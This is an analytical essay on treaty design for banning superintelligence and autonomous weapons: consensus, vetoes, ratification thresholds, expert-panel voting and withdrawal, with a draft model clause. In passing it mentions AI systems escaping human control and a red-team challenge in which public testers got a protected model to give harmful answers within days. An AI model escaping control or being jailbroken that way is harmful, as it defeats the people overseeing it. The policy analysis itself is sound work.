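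Officials were more positive. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

The Swiss are right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, since the experts may now draft a whole instrument instead of a set of elements. But "significant" seems too strong. The new mandate still requires consensus, as the old one did, so the states that objected to binding rules under the old mandate can object again.

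The majority could have refused the weak text. Stop Killer Robots had advised this before the conference, calling a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources". At the COP31 climate conference a day later, the EU and its allies rejected a text they thought too weak. Without an agreed text, the expert group in Geneva would probably have ended, and governments that had spent years on the subject may not have wanted to end without a result. Russia could therefore demand large concessions in return for letting the talks continue. But after a refusal, states that wanted a treaty could have started negotiating one elsewhere at once, whereas hesitant governments can now say that they are waiting for the experts to finish in 2028.

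### Why consensus might still be the right rule

Defenders of consensus in arms control can argue that a treaty has to include the states that own the weapons. A two-thirds vote in Geneva might have produced a protocol without Russia, the United States or Israel, and the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons would have carried on as before. A weaker text that all three states obeyed could protect more civilians. A veto forces the majority to find out what the military powers would accept.

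The history of landmines gives this argument some support. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, which they finished the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A ban that excludes the most heavily armed states is hard to sustain among their neighbours. Even so, well over a hundred countries gave up the weapon, and more than ninety destroyed stockpiles, which they would not have had to do if they had waited for consensus.

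The argument is weaker for the CCW because joining a protocol is optional. Russia could have let other states adopt one and then declined to join. Its veto therefore not only protected it from obligations it had not accepted but also prevented other states from making rules for themselves within the convention. Russia may have feared that everyone would judge its army by the protocol anyway. That is a real interest, but a much smaller one than not being bound by a treaty it had not signed.

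All this concerned weapons, and a ban on superintelligence differs in two ways. If eighty countries give up autonomous weapons and ten do not, there are probably still fewer such weapons and fewer victims, but if even one country builds superintelligence, the eighty that gave it up may be no safer than before. The case for including the leading powers is therefore stronger for an AI ban. The harm would also fall on different people, since an army that uses an autonomous weapon expects the enemy to suffer, while a government that lost control of a superintelligence would be among the first victims. A leading power that believed in this danger might therefore accept limits on superintelligence that it would never accept on drones.

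### Why a vote does not bind the losers

If advocates of an AI ban follow Tegmark's advice and find an assembly that votes, that assembly can adopt a text over objections. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference adopts a treaty's text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. But adopting a text only fixes its wording. The treaty binds only the states that then consent to it, usually by ratifying.

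Each state must therefore expressly agree to a new treaty before it is bound, and drafters cannot replace this requirement with a silence procedure. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty can impose a duty on a state that has not joined it only if that state expressly accepts the duty in writing. Tacit acceptance, which is used for shipping rules, works only among states that have already joined a treaty providing for it. The main exception is the UN Security Council, which can bind every UN member, but any permanent member can veto such a decision.

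A majority in one forum can adopt a treaty text that a single country has blocked in another. Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, and India blocked it there in August 1996. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly in New York, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The move took a few weeks and ended India's veto over the wording.

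India still had a second veto under Article XIV, which lets the treaty enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India objected to the clause, which made Indian ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect for everyone else.

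Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position. A state that has ratified can therefore regain its veto by withdrawing before the treaty enters into force. Each of these nine states blocks the treaty as long as its ratification is missing, and none has to object formally or give a reason. Because there are nine of them, no single state has to take the blame.

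The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring stations operate, and in the two decades after 1998 only North Korea announced a nuclear test. But until the treaty enters into force, no member can demand the on-site inspections it provides for.

### Deciding whose ratification is necessary

A country that stops its own AI companies while its rival continues could lose both the technology and its security, so it can reasonably want its obligations to begin only when the rival's do. A clause that requires named states to ratify before the treaty enters into force can provide that assurance. The test-ban treaty's mistake was to name too many states. If every named state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, a treaty that named five would have about a 77% chance of entering into force, and one that named 44 would have about a 10% chance.

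A drafter can also have a treaty take effect only after ratification by states that account for a set share of the dangerous activity. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could require ratification by states that together host, say, 80% of the world's computing power for AI. It would name no state, but any state or group of states hosting more than 20% could block it from taking effect. The parties would also need to measure computing power in a way that a reluctant state could not spend years disputing.

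The third possibility is a waiver. The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America set demanding conditions for its entry into force, but allowed each state to waive them for itself. Cautious states could ratify and wait for the conditions to be met, while states that waived them put the treaty into effect among themselves. Brazil ratified in 1968 without the waiver and was not bound until 1994. In an AI treaty, a waiver would prevent one holdout from blocking the treaty for everyone, although the leading AI states would be the least likely to use it.

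### Five routes to a ban

Each route to an AI ban removes some vetoes and leaves others in place.

| Route | Who can still block | Who stays unbound |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus forum, such as the CCW | Any member, over the text | Every state, until it ratifies the text |
| General Assembly vote | Just over a third of the states voting | Every state that does not ratify the resulting treaty |
| Treaty among the willing | Only the participants, under rules they choose | Every state that stays away |
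| Agreement between the leading AI states | Each of those states | All other states, until they join |
| Framework treaty with later binding majority decisions | Each state over its own entry, then a blocking coalition of the parties | States that never join, or that withdraw |

A consensus forum suits drafters who think a ban is useless without certain states and believe those states can be persuaded. It is a poor choice if one of those states is determined to prevent any ban, since that state can use the forum to prolong negotiations.

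The General Assembly has already produced a ban that the most powerful states opposed. In July 2017, a conference it had called adopted a complete ban on nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1. The treaty needed 50 ratifications, from any states, and entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, so it has not directly removed any warheads. An AI ban adopted the same way would have wide formal support and could make it more embarrassing for a government to allow the banned work or for a bank to finance it, but it would probably not stop an American or Chinese company.

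A treaty negotiated among willing states goes further in excluding opponents. In 1997, only states that had endorsed the aim of a total ban could participate fully in the final landmine talks, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, did not get them and stayed out. The text remained strong because the other states did not need American consent. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and other countries to prepare a similar process on autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months.

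For superintelligence, the value of this route depends on which states are willing to join. One Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A coalition that included these suppliers could refuse to sell to countries outside the ban, much as the ozone treaty's members refused to trade in the controlled chemicals with outsiders, although chips that companies already own would keep working. A coalition without the suppliers would have little to offer or withhold when asking others to stop. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, so the drafters would also have to find a way for it to take part.

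The leading AI states could first agree on a ban among themselves and let others join later. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took ten days in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Larger talks in Geneva had been stuck for years. Only these three states had to ratify the treaty, and it was in force by October. More than a hundred states joined later, but France and China did not. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, until 1980.

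The three founders also kept control of the terms, because an amendment needs a majority of the parties that includes all three of them. When other parties tried in 1991 to extend the treaty to underground tests, the United States refused, and the attempt failed. Countries that joined an American–Chinese agreement on AI could likewise be bound by a ban they could not widen.

This route needs the fewest consents and includes the states whose consent matters most, but it depends entirely on them. Needing few consents does not help if neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a ban. In September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, although American officials said that he and President Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference.

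A framework treaty with later majority decisions spreads the difficulty of agreeing on a ban over time. States would first join a treaty with modest duties, such as reporting large training runs, and would agree in advance that a specified majority could tighten its limits for everyone. The CCW is also a framework treaty but has no such clause, so each new protocol needs consensus and then binds only the states that ratify it. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol require neither consensus nor separate ratification.

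The ozone parties could adjust only the limits on substances already in the treaty. A drafter who hoped for a later ban on AI would therefore have to define the dangerous class of AI in the original treaty and set a loose limit on it, which a majority could later reduce to zero. The leading AI states would see the purpose of this clause and would probably demand a veto over adjustments, or votes in proportion to their computing power, before they joined. They might stay out if the drafter refused, but agreeing would let them block the ban when the majority proposed it.

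## Applying the rules to lifting an AI ban

Once an AI ban is in force, development stays prohibited by default. If lifting the ban requires consensus, a state that wanted to lawfully resume building superintelligence would need the consent of every government that still thinks the work is too dangerous.

Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and one of them moves to "permit this class of development", which might be AI systems trained with up to ten times as much computing power as the treaty allows. Under a sunset clause, the motion has to be different because the parties vote on renewing the ban rather than ending it.

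| Rule | Who can keep the ban | Who can end it | How a party could abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection-based consensus | One party that formally objects | All the parties, including those that say nothing | Object in order to sell its consent |
| Silence procedure | One party that objects before the deadline | The sponsor, if everybody else stays silent | Send out a long technical text with a short deadline |
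| Express yes from every party | One party that says no or nothing | All 100 together | Never answer, and never give a reason |
| Two thirds, with a majority in each of two groups | 34 parties, or half of a small group | 67 parties, if they include a majority of each group | Offer other states a share of the benefits for their votes |
| Reverse consensus | Only all 100 together | One party that refuses to reject the motion | Propose the motion as soon as its own companies are ready |
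| Sunset clause, with renewal by consensus | All the parties, by letting the renewal through | One party that objects to renewal | Demand a concession for each renewal |

Treating silence as consent is more dangerous when states lift a ban than when they impose one, because a government that misses the meeting unintentionally helps to permit the technology rather than prohibit it. Under a silence procedure, a sponsor could circulate a safety report of several hundred pages in August and allow thirty days for objections, and many foreign ministries employ nobody who could judge it. Cautious governments would probably learn to object to every such report without reading it, which would be an equally poor reason to keep the ban in force.

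Requiring every party's express agreement removes the first danger. But a party without a functioning government could then keep the ban in place for years without taking a position on it.

Under a double majority, the outcome depends heavily on how the drafter divides the parties. If the groups are ten leading AI states and the other ninety, lifting the ban takes 67 votes, including six from the ten. Five leading states could therefore keep the ban, perhaps because a sixth is ahead of them. A sponsor with the support of all ten would still need 57 other votes, and could offer those states access to the new system in exchange. Governments often trade votes this way, but such trades are a poor way to judge a safety report.

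A clause could let one party end a ban that the other 99 wanted to keep, although no drafter would do this openly. The clause might raise the limit automatically once an agency certifies a system as safe, unless the parties agree by consensus to stop it. The system's sponsor would never join that consensus, so the agency's certificate would be final.

### Who could end the ban under two existing drafts

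The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose Executive Council consists of the United States and China, prohibits training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar limit, agreed between China and the members of NATO, and focuses on how that limit should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
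| Who can change the limits | The Council, or a technical body whose decisions any Council member can veto | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
| Vote | Consensus of the Council | Agreement of the parties, or of a chosen subset |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | Five years, then agreed conditions, an agreed two-year extension or termination |
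| Withdrawal, for "extraordinary events" | 12 months' notice, and surrender of large chip clusters | Four months' notice |

Under the Scher draft, the United States and China could lift the ban alone. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend the review conferences, and the Council must send them any amendment it proposes, with its reasons, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to weaken it, and that a small Council can act quickly. They are right if only one of the two governments is under pressure, but no other country has a vote if both decide they are ready to build.

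The draft does not define consensus, and the effect of silence varies between its articles. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so silence from either side blocks it. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes to technical definitions, which include the training limit. This suggests that someone must then approve them. Article XIV lets the same body make such changes "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that a change stands unless one of the two members vetoes it. The draft sets no deadline for a veto. If Article XIV governs, the technical body could raise the limit a hundredfold without express agreement from either the United States or China.

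Raising the limit would not legalise superintelligence, because Article I prohibits it separately. But Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it, so in practice the limit is what keeps companies from building superintelligence.

The head of the technical body, the Director-General, can also change the limit at once when inaction "poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days unless the Council approves it. The article does not restrict this power to lowering the limit, though that seems to be its purpose. A Director-General who feared that a state outside the treaty was about to overtake everyone could raise the limit for a month, and any system trained in that month would still exist afterwards. Adding the words "to lower" to the article would prevent this.

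The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, and its decisions need consensus. Either member could therefore leave the post empty, as the United States has done with the WTO's appeal judges, and nobody could then use the emergency power.

None of the articles contains a test for lifting the ban. In the paper's main text, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that leaders might adopt. These include a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The conditions do not include public consent, although the paper begins by quoting the Statement, which includes a call for it.

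Finke starts from the premise that such conditions are hard to write now. The parties would impose the limit first and set up an organisation to work out, over five years, when development could safely resume. There is little precedent to copy. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, has criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before then.

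Finke does not specify what happens if the parties reach no agreement at the end of the fifth year. If they cannot agree on conditions, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it", but they might agree on neither. Finke also writes that the agreement should end after five years, so the limit would presumably lapse, as the WTO's ban on e-commerce duties did. Any party whose agreement was necessary could then end the limit by refusing every proposal. If a lawyer persuaded the others that the limit continued until they agreed to terminate it, the same party could keep it in force by refusing every proposal. Finke also leaves open whether the parties can extend more than once, and how the organisation would vote on whether somebody had met the conditions.

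### "Broad scientific consensus" as a voting rule

To apply the Statement's condition of broad scientific consensus, a drafter needs a list of experts, a question for them and a way of counting the answers. A panel of 40, the size of the UN's scientific panel on AI, could work under any of these rules:

| Rule | Who can withhold the finding | What one dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| No expert objects | Any member | Block the finding alone |
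| Three quarters of the panel affirm | 11 members, by dissenting or by not answering | Publish reasons and try to persuade ten others |
| A body certifies | Whoever controls the body | Very little, unless the dissenter runs it |

If each of the 40 experts independently has a 10% chance of objecting, a panel that can make a finding only when nobody objects will make one about 1.5% of the time. If the panel instead needs 30 of the 40 to affirm, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, it will make a finding more than 99% of the time. Most people would call 90% support a broad consensus, so a no-objection rule, which nearly always prevents a finding at that level of support, does not test for the consensus the Statement requires.

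If a single scientist could block the panel's decision, governments would also have a reason to influence who sits on it. A state that had lost its own veto could get it back by placing one loyal scientist on the panel. Under a three-quarters rule, the state would need eleven, which is harder to arrange and easier to notice.

A lone dissenter may still be right. In the Bonn experiment with jars of coloured balls, groups did badly when they could outvote the one person who had seen decisive evidence. An engineer who has found a way for a supposedly safe system to escape control is in the same position, and drafters should give that engineer time to convince the others.

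In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) would let an international agency lift the treaty's limit on computing power if it acquires "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" superintelligence. "They" appears to mean the agency, which would also do research on powerful AI, so its staff would be judging their own work. The draft has no voting rule for the agency. It also leaves unclear what would happen to the separate ban on superintelligence, which has no procedure for being lifted.

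The question put to the panel matters as much as how agreement is counted. A treaty could ask the panel for an overall forecast, such as the chance that unrestricted development would kill everyone within 25 years. Finke points out that governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and would then see the panel as a threat to their sovereignty.

The panel also has to combine its members' forecasts. Suppose the treaty permits development if the panel puts the risk below 1%, and 39 experts estimate 0.1% while one estimates 50%. The median is 0.1%, which would let the motion go ahead, but the average is about 1.35%, which would keep the ban in place. A drafter who wrote "the panel's average estimate" would have given each expert a veto, probably without intending to.

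The alternative is to ask about specific achievements, much as mathematicians award prizes for solving named problems. These are easier to verify, but a system can pass a test and still be unsafe. Finke describes a test in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A certificate should therefore be revocable, although revoking it would do little good once somebody had built a superintelligence that people could not control.

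A certifying body could at least be required to show its reasoning. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that people who approve an AI system document why they understand it well enough to decide. These people would have to explain any disagreement with outside sources, list what they did not understand and state whether it mattered. So far, Barrett and colleagues have tried the method on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, but have not given any decision-maker the tests they designed. Even so, a duty to answer dissent suits a three-quarters rule well, because an outvoted expert could not block the finding but could force the majority to reply in public.

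### "Strong public buy-in" as a voting rule

Measuring public consent requires the same choices, and the poll that Hardin reports shows how much they can change the result. Only 5% of Americans polled supported unregulated development as it is now. Max Tegmark claimed from this that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure presumably includes people who were unsure, so in effect he counted silence as a no. Someone who wanted to lift the ban could just as easily write a question that counted the unsure as in favor of lifting it.

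Requiring the public of every country to approve lifting the ban is the equivalent of letting any expert object. One electorate could then keep the ban in place for the whole world. In June 2008 Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty, which every member had to ratify, and delayed it for all 27 members. They approved it sixteen months later, after the other governments offered guarantees on matters such as tax and neutrality. A national vote therefore works much like a government's veto, including as a way to get concessions.

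If lifting the ban required the support of a set share of the world's population, one small country could not block it, but large countries would gain blocking power. China and India have more than a third of the world's people, so their publics could together defeat a motion that needed two thirds. Under any of these rules, a single dissenting citizen can only campaign.

Turnout raises the problem of silence again. In 1979 Scotland voted on having its own assembly, and 51.6% of voters said yes. The law also required yes votes from 40% of the registered electorate, and only 32.9% voted yes, so the proposal failed. Such a rule seems reasonable for an irreversible decision, because it would stop a small, enthusiastic minority from being mistaken for strong public support.

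The last option is for governments to certify that their own publics agree. This method takes the least effort and is the easiest to abuse, since a government that wants to build superintelligence has a strong incentive to say that its citizens want it too. A vote in parliament is somewhat better because it leaves a record, but in a one-party state the parliament would certify whatever the government asked.

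### Irreversible mistakes and permanent bans

The best argument for keeping the ban by default is that wrongly lifting it would be harder to correct than wrongly keeping it. The parties can lift an unnecessary ban at the next review, but if they lift it wrongly, there may be no next review. Restoring the ban would not remove systems that companies had already trained. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control the running of AI as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive measures.

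Suppose that losing control of superintelligence would be a thousand times worse than waiting another two years, and that the wait would reveal whether the safety case was wrong. Then lifting the ban now makes sense only if the chance that the safety case is wrong is below about one in a thousand. No panel could honestly offer that assurance about a technology it did not understand well, so the ban should continue if the parties are divided.

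Waiting also does harm that nobody can reverse. People will die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and a state outside the treaty may use the time to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Opponents of a single-objector veto can accept that the ban should be the default and still argue that one government should not be able to make a conditional ban permanent. If each of 100 parties objected at random 5% of the time, a motion to lift the ban would pass about once in 170 attempts. With a review every three years, that would take about five centuries on average. Real governments are more consistent than this, so a determined objector could block the motion for as long as it liked.

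A country that refuses to lift the ban might have reasons unrelated to safety. A country that is behind in AI gains from a rule that stops the leaders. A country that is secretly breaking the ban gains even more, because its veto prolongs a ban that restrains only those who obey it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, told Hardin that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A state that had met every safety condition but was still blocked by one refusal would find that description hard to believe.

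Such a state might leave the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple model of this decision for two rival powers. Each values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at W, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Let d be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first state to defect wins if it does not. Defecting is then worth W × (1 − d) × q, and a state stays if this is less than 1.

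If a state values victory at 2 and puts the risk of catastrophe at one in three, it stays in the ban unless its chance of winning is above 75%. If better safety research cuts the risk to 1%, the state defects when its chance of winning is just over 50%. Safety progress should help the parties agree to lift the ban, but it also makes breaking the ban more tempting when one objector keeps it in place. Aarne and Petrie built the model for secret violations. Open withdrawal gives the rival time to respond, which lowers the chance of winning (q), so the temptation to leave openly should be somewhat weaker.

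States sometimes leave treaties of unlimited duration. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. It used a clause on extraordinary events much like the clauses in the AI drafts. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from one state ended the limits for every party. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

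The AI drafts differ widely on how easy it should be to leave. Finke bases the four months' notice on the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started building one. But a departing member could also build one during those four months and start training on the day it left. If there were no credible outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets the notice at six months.

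The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make withdrawal useless as a way to resume AI development. A departing state must hand over or disable every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. As a last resort, other parties may then sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. These terms might restrain a small country, but the United States seems unlikely to dismantle its data centres on leaving, and China seems unlikely to bomb them if it did not. The draft also has no provision for a Council member's departure. If the Council consisted of the United States and China, and the United States left, China could amend the agreement alone.

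On balance, the danger of an irreversible mistake justifies requiring strong evidence to lift the ban, keeping the ban by default, and allowing enough time to examine every serious warning, but it is not evidence that the most reluctant of 100 governments is the best judge of the evidence.

### How well the compromises work

One compromise is to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, lowering a limit could require two thirds of those voting, and raising it three quarters of all parties. This makes the worse mistake, wrongly loosening a limit, less likely, but it also makes restrictions hard to remove. A government that expects a temporary restriction to become permanent will vote against it or refuse to join the treaty. The remedy is to let emergency restrictions expire unless the parties confirm them. Scher and colleagues set the deadline at thirty days, which seems short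 for a hundred governments.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet in the other direction, under which rules can only become more permissive. Users of AI chips would not have to fear that a later majority would impose abusive restrictions. Such a ratchet might suit a ban that started out very strict after a serious accident. But the parties could not tighten the rules in response to a danger they discovered later, which makes the ratchet unsuitable for most purposes.

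If loosening the ban takes a larger majority than tightening it, people will also argue about which threshold applies. For example, replacing a limit on computing power with a limit on capabilities would tighten the ban for some companies and loosen it for others. The safest test is to treat a decision as loosening if it permits anything the treaty had prohibited. Otherwise states could undo the ban through exemptions and new definitions that need only the smaller majority.

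Adjustable technical limits let the parties relax a ban in steps and learn from each one. For rules built into AI chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a value within a fixed range. The range is essential because without it, a limit could rise 100,000-fold through five tenfold increases, each modest enough to pass. Steps are also less reassuring if danger appears suddenly, because nobody knows in advance which step will go too far.

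A numerical limit can loosen even if nobody votes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, companies working under a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations could after five years train a system that would have needed 243 times as many operations at the start. Their draft restricts research to slow this down. If the restrictions worked badly, a government that wanted a looser ban could get one by blocking every proposal to lower the limit. A drafter can prevent this by having the limit fall each year on a fixed schedule unless the parties agree to stop it.

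Objections could also expire. A state would file its reasons, and the motion would wait for a year while experts examined them. The objection would then lapse unless the experts had found it convincing. Real warnings would still be examined, and a state that objected only to bargain would have much less leverage. If objections could run one after another, ten allies could delay the motion for ten years, so all objections to a proposal have to run over the same twelve months.

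Scheduled reviews force governments to look at the evidence, but they do not settle what happens if governments disagree. Reviews are safest when the ban continues by default. If the ban is due to lapse on a known date, companies that expect no renewal will spend the preceding years preparing to race, as Finke warns, and everybody with an interest will lobby over the renewal decision.

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to require fewer votes to keep a rule than to change it. In their scheme, AI chips would run under rules that expired after, say, three months. Every approving state would have to sign a change, but a majority could extend the existing rules, and the chips would lock only if neither happened. Finke's plan could likewise let a majority extend the limit when the parties could not agree on conditions. The threat of a shutdown would still give some states leverage. If there were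 only three approvers, two could refuse an extension until the third met their demands.

### A model clause

The following clause combines several of these compromises.

1. The prohibition continues until the parties relax it under this article. If they reach no decision, it remains in force.
2. Any decision that permits a prohibited activity is a relaxation, whatever its form.
3. A party may propose a relaxation for a defined class of development. The secretariat shall send the proposal and the evidence to all parties at least 180 days before the vote.
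4. The parties may vote only if 30 of the 40 members of the scientific panel affirm in writing that development of that class will be safe and controllable. The panel shall publish and answer every dissent.
5. A relaxation requires yes votes from three quarters of all parties, including a majority of the listed AI states and a majority of the others. An abstention or absence counts as a no. A party may vote yes only if its legislature or its voters have approved the proposal.
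6. A relaxation takes effect 60 days after the vote. If a party objects in writing within that time and identifies evidence that the panel has not considered, the relaxation takes effect 12 months after the vote, provided that 30 panel members then still affirm. Further objections do not extend this period.
7. Two thirds of the parties present and voting may tighten a limit. The tighter limit ends after two years unless the same majority renews it.
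8. The parties shall meet every two years to review all limits and vote on any proposal that meets paragraph 4.
9. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice and remains bound until the notice ends.

With 100 parties, any 26 could keep the ban under this clause, even by doing nothing. Half of the listed AI states could also keep it, as could 11 of the experts. No state could end the ban alone. A single state could delay a relaxation by about ten months, but it could prevent one only by changing the experts' minds.

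The clause does not specify who appoints the panel, and a group of governments that chose 11 of its members would have a veto. Nor does it specify which AI states are listed or how the list would change. If only four states were listed, any two could keep the ban in place. Paragraph 5 offers little protection where the government controls the legislature. Paragraph 9 would delay a great power for a year only if that power chose to wait.

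The hardest problem is that paragraph 4 requires the experts to affirm that a class of AI will be safe before anyone may develop it, but some of the evidence they need may come only from building and testing such a system. Such a test would itself require a relaxation, and the clause does not specify how the panel could approve the first one.
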